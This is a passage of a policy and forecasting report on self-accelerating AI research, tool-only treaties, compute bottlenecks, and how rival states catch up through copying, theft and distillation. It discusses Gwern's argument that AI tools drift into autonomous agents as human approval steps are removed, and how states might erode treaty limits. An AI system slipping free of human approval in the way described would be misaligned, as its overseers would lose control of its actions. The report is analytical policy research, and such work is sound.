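The rate of software progress is just as uncertain. Many estimates of r assume that the training compute needed for a given result falls threefold each year. Epoch AI now guesses that it falls about tenfold, with a plausible range from twofold to fiftyfold. Using the tenfold figure would roughly double those estimates, so they can't settle whether r is above 1.

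### Fifteen per cent per index point

Waiting for full automation isn't necessary. Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition that also works while AI only helps people, and they fill it in with current data. It multiplies three quantities:

returns to research × research gain per index point × index points per unit of efficiency > 1.

Cunningham and colleagues set the returns to research at 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year. They estimate from past models that doubling efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 4.5 points.

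Suppose a lab doubles its research effort, which makes its software twice as efficient and its next model score 4.5 points higher. To double efficiency again just as quickly, the lab must double its research effort again. If it adds no people or chips, the increase has to come entirely from the better model, so a 4.5-point gain must double research productivity, or raise it by about 15% per point.

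The observed gain is lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI sped up engineers at all. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain in productivity from Mythos Preview. Taking that at face value gives

4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09,

or 9% per point. The true figure is probably lower still. A twofold gain, the top of the range in METR's survey, would mean only 4% per point. Research output also rises by less than labour productivity.

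But 9% is an average, and AI has recently become more useful to researchers. If productivity doubled over the first 11 points and doubled again over the last five, the recent gain would already be 15% per point. The threshold could also be wrong. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Epoch AI guesses, the returns to research are about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the observed 9%. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If that means research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year, the returns to research could be below 1 and the threshold above 15%.

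Cunningham and colleagues conclude that progress is not yet self-sustaining but could soon be. That seems a fair reading, though there is wide uncertainty in both directions.

### Does METR's assessment change this?

Cunningham and colleagues' paper is dated September 15, 2026, seven weeks before METR reported that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled. A doubled pace doesn't necessarily mean that the condition for an explosion now holds.

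A labour uplift of 2.5-fold or 5.3-fold could explain the doubling, depending on the assumption about experiment compute. On Cotra's estimate, the uplift would be about 10-fold. Anthropic's models gained about 29 points on the company's own index in the same year. If all of the uplift arrived in that year, productivity rose by 3%, 6% or 8% per point. All three figures are well below 15%, because the models gained so many points while they were becoming more useful. The comparison with 15% is rough, since points on Anthropic's index are not quite the same as points on the public one.

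METR's finding makes it much harder to believe that AI has no effect on the pace of progress, but it is weaker evidence that the pace will keep rising. Two straight lines, one steeper than the other, fit METR's data reasonably well, and a one-off gain would produce the same pattern. Evidence of self-sustaining acceleration would require the slope to keep rising while staff and chips stayed constant, and no leading lab is running that experiment. Anthropic's spending on compute grows about fourfold a year, so its progress could keep accelerating for years even if r is below 1.

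### Experiments on a fixed number of chips

The estimates of r so far treat research as something that more researchers can always speed up. In practice, AI researchers would have to share a fixed number of chips for their experiments. Ho and Whitfill show how much this could matter. If labour and experiment compute combine in a Cobb-Douglas function and only labour grows, then

effective r = labour's share × r.

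With a labour share of one third, the language-model estimate falls from 1.89 to 0.63 and the computer-vision estimate from 1.26 to 0.42. Greenblatt's guess of 0.55 for the labour share gives 1.04 and 0.69, which puts language models almost exactly on the threshold.

If compute is harder to replace than Cobb-Douglas assumes, progress hits a ceiling. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works through a CES function with equal weights for labour and compute. However many AI researchers a lab adds, the pace of software progress can't rise above

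2^(σ/(1−σ))

times its starting level, where σ is the elasticity of substitution. An elasticity of 0.83 allows a 32-fold speed-up. At 0.5 the limit is twofold. Even a twofold speed-up could win a race, but it would be a one-off gain.

The main reply is that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. Forethought points out that training has become far more efficient over time, so a lab can repeat last year's experiment with much less compute. A fixed supply of chips would then run more and more experiments, and the limit they set on progress would rise as software improved.

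Gains from better software can compound if researchers can learn what they need from models of a fixed quality, because the same chips can then train more of them. They won't compound if useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the biggest training runs, since better software doesn't increase the number of such runs that a given set of chips can complete. Whitfill and Wu could not establish which case is closer to the truth. Researchers already extrapolate from small models to large ones, as Chan and colleagues note, and AI might help them do it better.

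Training time also limits how quickly gains can compound. A large training run can take three months or more, however skilled the lab's researchers are. In a 16-month race, a state could complete at most five such runs one after another, so AI models would have few chances to help build their successors. A lab can partly get around this limit by improving an existing model with more post-training, or by using efficiency gains to shorten the runs. Neither Chan and colleagues nor anyone they cite has good evidence on how much this would help.

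### Ideas that pay off only at scale

Some of the past progress that economists credit to research may have come from larger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues found evidence for this by training old and new network designs at several small scales. According to Epoch AI, the LSTM, an older type of language network, needed 6.3 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach the same result in runs of 10^15 calculations. In runs 30 times as large, it needed 26 times as much. If the trend continued to 10^23 calculations, it would need more than 20,000 times as much.

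Most of that gain came from the switch to the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), the improvements that help equally at every scale amounted to a factor of only about 2.6 between 2012 and 2023, or 9% a year.

If this is right, the historical values of r are too high, because they include progress from scaling up a few good ideas as if it came from researchers continuing to find new ones. AI researchers working with fixed training compute would get only the small gains.

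Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case. Suppose T is training compute, A is the level of the lab's software, and capability is the smaller of T × A and T × T. With T at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising A further, even to 1,000, adds nothing until the lab has more compute. If T then rises to 20 with A still at 1,000, capability rises to 400.

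In a case like this, a leader under a tool-only agreement could collect ideas for years with little benefit, then gain a great deal as soon as it started large training runs. But it couldn't check beforehand which ideas would work at that scale.

There are good reasons to doubt the extreme case. Gundlach and colleagues' largest experiments used about 10^18 calculations, so they had to extrapolate over five orders of magnitude to get the 20,000-fold figure. Epoch AI notes that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute. Better training data probably explains that more easily than old ideas working better at larger scale, and AI may be able to produce better data without larger training runs.

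Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that labs may have found ideas that suit large runs because they expected to have ever more compute. If compute stopped growing, labs would have reason to look for ideas that suit small runs, as academic researchers already do. Nobody knows how many such ideas there are. Epoch AI thinks they are probably hard to find, because otherwise people would have found them already, so it considers an explosion less likely. But it still gives roughly a 15% chance that software becomes 100,000 times as efficient within a year of AI research being automated.

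### Tasks only people can do

The tasks that AI can't do also hold up progress, however fast AI does its share. Economists call this the Baumol effect.

Tadepalli's October 2026 paper builds it into the Jones model by separating two kinds of improvement. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and *efficiency* is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of compute. Both have to improve fast enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, and neither can make up for the other. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks faster and then waits for people. If only capability improves, the same chips are spread over more tasks, so each task gets less AI labour.

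Each kind of improvement has its own version of r. For efficiency, Tadepalli divides the growth of efficiency by the growth of research staff:

0.92 ÷ 0.86 ≈ 1.07.

Capability is harder to estimate because nobody has a full list of research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and software accounts for a little under half of that growth. Tadepalli estimates from the spread of task lengths in METR's tests that each doubling lets AI do about 60% of the remaining human work. The resulting return is 3.45, far above the threshold. This estimate relies heavily on the assumptions that real research tasks have a similar spread of lengths and that length is what makes them hard for AI.

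When Tadepalli drew all the inputs at random from plausible ranges, both returns were above 1 in 49% of draws. In another 37%, capability improved fast enough but efficiency did not. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion. A more useful result is that the outcome depends heavily on how fast efficiency grows. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

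The model leaves out experiment compute, so these results are too optimistic about acceleration. The efficiency returns are only 1.07, so even a mild shortage of chips for experiments would push them below the threshold of 1. With Ho and Whitfill's labour share of one third, they would fall to about 0.36.

By contrast, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues argue in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026) that the remaining human tasks need not prevent explosive growth. According to Chan and colleagues, the paper finds that automation can in principle overcome this bottleneck if it advances fast enough in both software and hardware research. In the paper's account, software progress doesn't have to drive growth alone, because AI also helps produce better chips, and more chips make it possible to run more AI researchers and more experiments.

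Better AI also earns more money, which pays for more compute. Cunningham and colleagues include this financial loop in a fuller version of their condition, and it can make progress accelerate even if the software loop alone is too weak. These arguments are plausible over a decade but weaker for a 16-month race, because a new chip takes about two years to get from final design to data centres, and a secret program has no customers to pay for its expansion.

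### Compounding with narrow tools alone

Under a tool-only agreement, the tasks that only people can do limit research much more. Narrow tools can get faster and cheaper, but the agreement stops them from taking over most other research work. In Tadepalli's terms, efficiency can improve while capability stays almost fixed.

The same model gives the most that such tools could add. If AI can do a share α of research tasks, then even with unlimited AI labour, people and AI together can't produce more than

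(1 ÷ (1 − α))^(1/(1−σ))

times as much research as people alone, where σ now measures how easily one research task can replace another. Suppose the tools do all the coding, and coding used to take half of researchers' time. The limit is then 2.5 times with an elasticity of 0.25, four times with 0.5 and 5.9 times with 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses. With Greenblatt's weight for labour, those uplifts would make software progress 1.7 to 2.7 times as fast. This would take an instant, free coding tool. The assistant that Google tested in 2024 added about 7%.

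Kernel tools stop helping once kernels reach the chip's limit. Cunningham and colleagues use the term "growth spurt" for a burst of progress that ends this way. It can look like self-sustaining acceleration until the tool runs out of things to improve. A chip-design tool has more left to improve, but each new generation of chips takes years to arrive.

A leader that keeps to the agreement can therefore expect a series of one-off gains from its tools. It would start a race with better software and a somewhat faster pace, but without compounding progress. Compounding could begin only after the agreement breaks, when one of the states has agents good enough to take over research from people.

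## What narrow tools give a general-agent program, and what they do not

The biggest speed-ups in AI research so far have come from systems built on general-purpose models, which a strict tool-only agreement would forbid. Tools that almost any agreement would allow have sped up research much less. So the value of a lead in tools depends first on which tools the agreement allowed the leader to build.

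### Three versions of the agreement

A strict agreement would allow only tools that do one class of task and contain no general-purpose model. Engineers could keep code completion, classical tuners such as TPE, and layout tools such as AlphaChip. Google's 2024 trial may overstate how much such code completion helps, because it also tested a feature that turns plain English into code, which requires a fairly general language model.

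A moderately strict agreement would allow general-purpose models inside tools, as long as each tool handled only one class of task and a person started every job and applied the result. It would permit AlphaEvolve, a model that recommends experiments, and a coding agent that works while an engineer watches.

A loose agreement would forbid only agents that can do most kinds of work. It would still allow agents that do only AI research, even unattended for days, because research is a single field.

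| Agreement | Main evidence that remains | Software progress compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | Google's 2024 trial, tests of classical tuners | About 1.08 times |
| Middling | Interactive coding agents on GitHub, AlphaEvolve, *TasteVal* | 1.3 to 1.9 times |
| Loose | The pace of progress at Anthropic | 1.6 to 2.1 times |

The middle estimate multiplies the results of separate tests, using Greenblatt's rule and assuming that coding used to take half of researchers' time. It is probably too high because it counts GitHub commits, which grew much more than finished software did. The loose estimate comes from AI's likely share of the acceleration at Anthropic.

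The biggest step is from the strict definition of a narrow tool to the middling one. GitHub commits follow the same pattern, since the move from autocomplete to interactive agents added far more commits than the move to autonomous agents. Letting tools contain general-purpose models seems to matter more than letting them work unattended. This complicates drafting a treaty, because a general-purpose model is also the most expensive part of a general agent.

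### What existing proposals would allow

Three published plans resemble a tool-only agreement, but they treat AI research very differently. In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Aguirre proposes capping training at 10^27 calculations and the running of an AI system at 10^20 calculations per second. Aguirre would also make developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine high capability, generality and autonomy. Systems that lack one of these properties could qualify for ordinary liability. A kernel optimiser would probably qualify, and so might a general-purpose coding model that can do little without a person.

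The four main provisions don't limit the use of such tools for AI research, but a footnote recommends forbidding systems that can "autonomously self-improve". In practice, Aguirre's rules are close to the middling agreement.

*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan from the campaign group ControlAI, is much stricter. It aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years, and one of its conditions is that no AI may improve other AIs. In an online discussion of the plan, one reader objected that this condition guards against few additional dangers and would be either too unpopular to adopt or too weak to be useful. The reply was that the condition covers only "found systems", meaning programs produced by an optimisation process rather than written by hand.

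Read literally, that definition sorts tools by how people made them, not by how general they are. A lab could still tune its models with TPE, because TPE is a hand-written program. But it could not use a code-completion model to write training code, because that model is a trained network, even though it is a very narrow tool.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would restrict research into better methods for training general-purpose AI if they would significantly raise capabilities or dramatically cut the compute required. It would also restrict the design of better AI chips, partly because a data centre with more efficient chips uses less electricity and is easier to hide. AI for specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal.

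MIRI's draft would prevent a state from freely building a lead in AI chip design. It would also restrict much of the search for better architectures and optimisers for general-purpose models. Kernel tools would probably remain unrestricted, since a 1% saving like Google's is not dramatic.

Even a state that made a discovery would struggle to use it under the draft. Training runs above 10^22 calculations could use only methods on an approved list, and inspectors would treat a novel method as evidence of forbidden research. Runs above 10^24 calculations would be banned, apart from special exemptions. A leading state with a better optimiser could therefore try it only in small runs, and only if the research behind it was legal.

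MIRI's draft treaty lets people keep using existing general-purpose models. That was easier to defend in 2025, when MIRI's team judged it was not obvious that those models could do much to advance superintelligence by themselves. The team acknowledged that if AI could automate a substantial part of AI development, it would be necessary to control how people use models, which is more invasive than controlling training. By August 2026, Claude was leading 26% of the research work at Anthropic, so a treaty negotiated now would probably need controls on use.

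More conventional policy advice assumes that AI research will be automated. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (2026), a post on the blog Noahpinion, recommends developing technology to verify agreements between states that distrust each other, keeping international cooperation on automated AI research possible, and extending the US lead over China in the meantime.

A tool-only agreement that permitted research tools would therefore allow more AI research than either ControlAI's plan or MIRI's draft. If governments followed those plans closely, the leader in narrow tools would have a much smaller lead to turn into a lead in general agents.

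### What a general-agent program needs

A state that starts a general-agent program needs much more than fast researchers. The table shows how much of the rest a tool program already supplies.

| Ingredient | Under a strict agreement | If tools may contain general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Large base model | Missing | Largely in place |
| Training environments for long tasks | A few, mostly for code | More, but still mostly for code |
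| Experience with large training runs | Little | Up to the size the agreement allows |
| Compute | Chips for experiments and for running tools | Probably many more chips |
| Staff | Engineers and some researchers | Also people who have trained large models |

A program that builds only narrow tools has little use for a large base model. Training AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, took about a hundred-thousandth of the compute used to train GPT-4. To build a general agent, the leader in such tools would have to collect the data and pre-train a model from scratch. A leader whose coding tools already contained a general-purpose model could skip that stage and might need only new scaffolding and more post-training.

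Training environments are practice tasks in which a model takes many steps and receives a score at the end. Programs that build narrow tools produce some of the parts, such as software tests, kernel timers and formulas that rate chip layouts, which all suit work that a computer can check quickly. A general agent also has to practise work such as running a project for several months, where good performance is hard to define and scores arrive slowly. Cunningham and colleagues note that developers are only beginning to learn how to build better environments, although AI could help design them. A coding assistant would speed up the programming, but people would still have to decide what counts as good work.

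How much experience a state can gain with large training runs depends on the agreement's compute limit, and the proposed limits differ by a factor of a thousand. MIRI's draft would cap a run at 10^24 calculations, and Aguirre would cap it at 10^27. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24, which is about four times MIRI's limit and 1/250 of Aguirre's.

A team that has trained only small models would not know which of its discoveries work at full scale, and it would encounter many of the problems of a huge training run for the first time. Few people have experience with runs that large. MIRI's team cites a 2025 interview in which David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI research lab, said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a giant compute budget to develop a frontier model.

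Chips carry over more easily from a narrow-tool program to a general-agent program, but the leader may have to rewire the chips. As MIRI's draft explains, training a large model with 2025 methods needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished one. Inspectors could therefore require slow network cables, which would let a data centre run tools but not train a frontier model. A leader whose data centres met that rule would have plenty of computing power but would need to replace much of the network before a large training run.

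Staff are the part of a narrow-tool program that would transfer best to a general-agent program. The paper on the Chinese model Kimi K2 lists 168 authors, the one on DeepSeek-V3 lists 199, and OpenAI named 470 contributors to GPT-5. A large tool program would employ at least that many engineers, and most would know how to write training code and keep large chip clusters running. MIRI's team would want to monitor the jobs of people who used to do restricted research, and cites a centre founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work. Tool programs could employ former frontier researchers in the same way, but this would also keep those researchers in practice and ready to switch to general-agent work.

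A general-agent program could also use much of what the tools have already produced. Faster kernels speed up an agent's training if it uses the same operations on the same chips, and a good optimiser like Muon can train many kinds of model. The tools' own skills would be less useful. For example, a network that has learned to place blocks on a chip has learned nothing that would help an agent plan a project.

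### Drexler's case for research without agents

The table treats tools as parts of a later program. But in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that a collection of tools could automate AI research completely, without any general agent.

Drexler starts from how people already develop AI, dividing the work into tasks with limited goals, such as preparing data, proposing a design, training a model and testing it. An AI service can take over each task and return a result using a set amount of time and computing power. The services then help build better services, so AI technology improves faster and faster. No single system rewrites itself or pursues a goal of its own, and people can still decide what to develop.

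If this is right, a tool-only agreement need not slow AI research much, but whoever owns the services could build a general agent fairly easily, since it would be one more product to develop. Drexler saw little reason to build one, because services could provide the same benefits with less risk, but a state that has just discovered a rival's secret program would have a reason.

The fast conversion that Drexler describes would help a leader that wants to respond quickly, but it would require a far more complete set of tools than a strict agreement allows. Drexler's services cover all of research, including inventing new services for new tasks. The legal tools cover coding, tuning, kernels and chip layout, and people still supply the ideas and choose the direction.

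The AI researcher Richard Ngo raised a simpler objection to Drexler's "comprehensive AI services" (CAIS) in *Comments on CAIS* (2019). Ngo argued that because people naturally think in terms of individuals with goals, researchers would be biased towards building a single agent even if services worked just as well. Under a treaty, this bias would make the rules harder to keep, though it doesn't show that services are technically worse.

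*AGI Safety from First Principles* (Ngo, 2020) argues that some jobs provide too little experience for an AI to learn them directly. A chief executive may wait years to find out whether a decision was right, so an AI could not practise the job millions of times, as it can a board game. It would have to learn general skills elsewhere and apply them to the job. If this is right, a state could perfect separate tools for a hundred tasks without getting much closer to an agent that can run a company.

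A defender of Drexler could reply that nobody has to automate the executive's job as a whole. One service could forecast sales, another could draft plans, and a person could choose among the plans. That would work for many jobs, but it would give the leader in narrow tools a well-equipped human manager rather than a general agent.

Events since 2019 have supported Ngo's view of how AI develops. Companies trained general-purpose models first, rather than building a complete set of narrow services and then combining them. Many of today's best research tools are those models with special software around them. Drexler was right that AI could speed up research before any one system could do everything, but the most useful "services" already contain much of what an agent needs.

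### Gwern's case that tools become agents

Drexler's picture also assumes that the services can remain tools as they improve. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, disputed this in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). In the essay, a tool only provides information and leaves every action to a person, while an agent acts for itself.

Gwern's first argument is economic. A person who has to approve each action slows the system down, so whoever removes that person gains an advantage. The delay matters more as the tool gets faster. A program that runs five-minute experiments one after another can finish 288 in a day. If a person has to approve each one during an eight-hour shift, it finishes at most 96. Approving experiments in batches would recover most of the loss, but the person would then check each one less carefully.

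The second argument is that making choices also improves a system's intelligence. A system learns more from the same computing power if it can choose which data to study, how long to think about a problem, which experiment to run next and how to design its own network. Each of these choices is an action, even if the system never affects anything outside the computer. The best tool would therefore be an agent internally. The controller in Zoph and Le's architecture search fits this description well.

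A good reply to this second argument is that a classical tuner such as TPE also chooses its own experiments, but it can only pick values for settings that a person listed. Choosing within a fixed search is very different from pursuing goals across most kinds of work, yet TPE tied with an agent at tuning a small model.

The reply holds only for narrow jobs. TPE could not have found the bug that an agent spotted in the NanoGPT program, because the bug was not in any list of settings TPE could search. A tool that has to cover more of the research process gains more from being able to read, write and try things freely, and those abilities bring it closer to being a research agent.

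Gwern's argument therefore seems stronger as a prediction about treaties than as a claim about every tool. States would have a constant incentive to let their tools take one more step without approval, and each step would be too small to look like a violation. After several years, a strict agreement could turn into a middling one without anyone formally changing it. The leader would then be much closer to a general agent than the treaty implied, and so would any other state that had stretched the rules as far.

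### Narrow and broad capability

Even the kind of research agent Gwern expects may not be good at much besides research. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this in their economic model by separating *narrow capability*, the ability to improve AI algorithms, from *broad capability*, the ability to do work that matters to the rest of the economy. Better algorithms raise both, but only narrow capability feeds back into research.

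AI research could therefore accelerate by itself while broad capability improved slowly. The outcome depends on how much each improvement in software adds to broad capability:

speed of broad progress = broad gain per doubling of software efficiency ÷ time per doubling.

Suppose each doubling takes 11% less time than the last, as in the earlier example of self-sustaining acceleration. Broad progress speeds up only if the gain from each doubling shrinks by less than 11%. If the gain shrinks by 20%, broad progress slows even though software keeps improving faster.

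For instance, the first doubling might take six months and add ten points of broad capability, or 1.7 points a month. The fourth would take 4.2 months but add only 5.1 points, or 1.2 a month. The total gain could never exceed 50 points, however many doublings followed.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest data as the most likely reason for such a decline. Larger models and better algorithms may be enough to beat people at optimising programs, since computers already do better than people at many well-defined optimisation tasks. But practical work may require data that is slow to collect. A leader with excellent research tools would still have to wait for that data, and a defector that had started collecting it eight months earlier would keep much of its head start.

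The split is a deliberate simplification. Skill at improving algorithms probably comes with skill at other work that is easy to check, including much of programming and mathematics. An agent that excelled at all of this would be useful for far more than AI research. It could still be poor at jobs where success is hard to judge, so progress would be very uneven.

There is some evidence against a steep decline. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen by a roughly constant amount each time training compute doubled, over a very wide range. If better software works like extra compute, the gains from it have also stayed roughly constant. But the index consists of benchmarks, which mostly test things that are easy to score, so it might not show a slowdown in the abilities a general agent needs.

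The economic evidence suggests the opposite, though it is weak. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. Firms are slow to adopt new technology, and most of that period came before the best agents, so we can infer little from the survey about what a determined government could do with today's models.

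Cunningham and colleagues expect narrow capability to reach self-sustaining acceleration before broad capability does, but they also describe how narrow progress could lead to broad progress. A system optimized only for its score on research benchmarks might discover a method for learning new tasks from very few examples and continuing to learn during use, which would make scarce data much less of an obstacle. If the leader's tools found such a method, a research lead could quickly become a general one, unless the defector obtained a description of the method and used it too.

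## Estimating how much of the lead a rival can copy

If the leader used its tools to find a much better way to train AI, a defector that learned of it within weeks would lose little by not finding it first. The same goes for smaller improvements. In a race, the leader benefits only from advantages the defector has not yet copied.

Copying puts a cap on the lead. Suppose the leader's software improves one and a half times as fast as the defector's for four years. Without copying, the leader ends up two years ahead, measured at the defector's pace. If the defector can copy everything after seven months, it is never further behind than the leader was seven months ago, so the lead is only

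7 × 1.5 = 10.5 months.

It would be no larger after ten years. Once copying works, the delay matters more than how long the leader has had better tools.

### Competing with a tenth of the compute

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026) is the most useful analysis of catching up. It concerns companies with about a tenth of the leaders' compute. In 2025, for example, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. A company that far behind can try to invent better methods faster than the leaders, copy the leaders' methods, or train on the outputs of the leaders' models. To close the gap, it needs something that benefits the leaders less, because a tenfold gap stays tenfold if both sides become twice as efficient.

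Epoch AI thinks companies with less compute probably invent more slowly than the leaders. The leaders can test more ideas, some of which help mainly at large scale, and they can pay their staff more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, about twice as much as at DeepSeek even after adjusting for the cost of living. Google or OpenAI developed the modern transformer-based language model, the rules for predicting how models improve with size, and reasoning models. Companies with less compute could still invent faster, since a shortage of chips gives researchers a reason to try risky ideas that save compute, and DeepSeek has produced several good ones. Leaders may also be more cautious because a failed training run costs them more.

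### Papers, people and theft

A published paper gives everyone the idea, and often the code, on the same day. Publication doesn't favour either side, because the leader can read the rival's papers too, but anything the leader publishes soon stops being part of its lead.

Even an unpublished method is easier to work out once people know that it works. Google DeepMind at first released only an outline of how AlphaFold 2 predicted protein shapes. Within seven months, a small academic team had built RoseTTAFold. It scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2, and used roughly half the training compute. After OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, several other companies had reasoning models of their own within months. One of these, DeepSeek-R1, may have needed only a tenth of o1's training compute, although the figure for o1 is a guess. Epoch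 AI has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced o1's method in about two weeks.

Even a company that knew exactly how a rival's model worked on the day of its release might need three months to train its own, and the rival would keep improving in the meantime. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend far more on experiments than on final training runs, so copying has not saved them most of the cost of research.

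Hiring passes on knowledge that nobody writes down, such as which ideas failed and how to rescue a training run that is going wrong. A few experienced people could save a new program months. But researchers move in both directions, and the best-funded labs attract many from universities and smaller companies. A secret program also cannot advertise what it is hiring for, and the leader might notice if its own specialists started leaving for a rival state.

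Theft favours the state that is behind, because it has more to gain from the other's secrets. A thief with enough chips can run a stolen model immediately and avoids the whole cost of training it. Stolen training code and experiment records take longer to use, but they also help with the next model. Nobody can reliably estimate how much rivals gain this way, since a successful theft may never become public.

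### Open models and distillation

The developer of an *open-weight* model publishes the weights, so anyone can download the model and run it on their own chips. A rival that does this gets the model's abilities immediately, but usually not the data and methods that produced them. The leader can download the model too, but gains less if its own models are better.

Chinese companies publish many of the best open models. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US government commission on China, argues that this openness helps Chinese labs stay close to the frontier despite limited compute, because wide use of a model leads to improvements that its developer can adopt. People had built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models by March 2026.

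Distillation works on closed models too, because it needs only their answers to a large number of questions. DeepSeek passed much of R1's reasoning ability to smaller models with about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 10 million exchanges with Claude, which could amount to 100 billion tokens. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, a US government science adviser, has made a similar accusation against Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models (*Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*).

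The results for R1 show how much survives in smaller models. Active parameters are the weights that a model uses for each token.

| Model | Active parameters | Contest mathematics (AIME) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, large | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, medium | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, small | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

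Such scores are hard to convert into a saving in compute. Distilling R1 cut the pre-training compute needed for a given GPQA score several-fold, but on MATH, an easier mathematics test, the saving was at least a hundredfold. Broader comparisons suggest smaller savings. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens, and distillation was only part of its training method. People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to the much smaller GPT-5 mini only 56% of the time, though the small model does noticeably worse on some tests. Epoch AI concludes, with little confidence, that distillation can cut the compute needed for a broad range of abilities several-fold.

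That would narrow a tenfold gap considerably but not close it. Distilled models may do better on popular benchmarks than in general use, and a leader can keep its best model to itself. The smaller company also has to build practice environments and do its own reinforcement learning. Epoch AI doubts that all three approaches together make up for having a tenth of the compute, but doesn't rule it out, especially if someone makes another breakthrough as large as reasoning models.

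### How far behind the followers are

Every model that has led the Epoch Capabilities Index since 2023 came from the United States. Epoch AI calculates that Chinese models have been seven months behind on average, with a range of four to 14 months. A separate Epoch AI analysis found that the best open-weight models were four months behind the best closed ones between January and May 2026. The four-month estimate treats an open model as level with an older closed one if the difference between their scores could plausibly be chance. If the open model has to score higher outright, the lag is six months.

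The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests, some of them private. In May, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. By July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model was about as capable as GPT-5.2, released six months before it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* has the newest figures, which cover particular skills.

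| Published in 2026 | Model or group | What the tests covered | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI) | General ability | About 8 months |
| May | Best open-weight models (Epoch AI) | General ability | 4 to 6 months |
| July | GLM-5.2 (CAISI) | General ability | About 6 months |
| September | Open-weight models (Epoch AI) | Visual and spatial reasoning | About 7 months |
| October | GLM-5.3 (Epoch AI) | Computer security | 6 to 7 months |

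The private tests matter because followers look better on public ones. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was level with American models released two months earlier, not eight. DeepSeek's own paper estimates a longer lag of three to six months, as CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* notes. GLM-5.2 shows the same pattern. It solved 75% of the problems on a well-known public test of fixing software, against 81% for GPT-5.5, but scored 42% against 78% on PortBench, a private CAISI test that involves rewriting programs in another language.

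The gap may be even larger on long tasks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested models on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average and GLM-5.2 completed 11, while the strongest American models averaged 28.5. A general agent has to do long tasks reliably, so a follower might be further from having one than its overall score suggests.

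Reports conflict on whether the gap is shrinking. Bloomberg Intelligence put the difference in scores at 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a figure of about 3% in October. But a percentage gap can shrink simply because both sides are close to full marks. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned of a lag of up to nine months, caused partly by export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

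Estimates of how far Chinese models lag behind American ones differ partly because analysts calculate the lag differently. Companies release models months apart, and two models rarely have the same score, so an analyst has to compare a Chinese model with the next American model above it, the next one below it, or a trend line. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers the trend line because the other two methods overstate or understate the lag. Six to eight months seems a reasonable summary of the lag for 2026.

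Comparing two models gives a rough check on how much compute distillation saves. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on Epoch AI's index, to GPT-5's 150. Epoch AI puts its training compute at 5.8 × 10^24 calculations, about an eleventh of a speculative estimate for GPT-5. Ordinary progress over those months would cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.7 if software efficiency triples each year, or by a factor of three if it grows tenfold. That leaves a factor of roughly four to seven unexplained, or a little less given Kimi's lower score.

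This is close to the several-fold saving that Epoch AI expects from distillation, but tuning to public benchmarks could explain part of it. The comparison supports Epoch AI's view that followers can get surprisingly close with a fraction of the compute but have not taken the lead.

### Followers use research tools too

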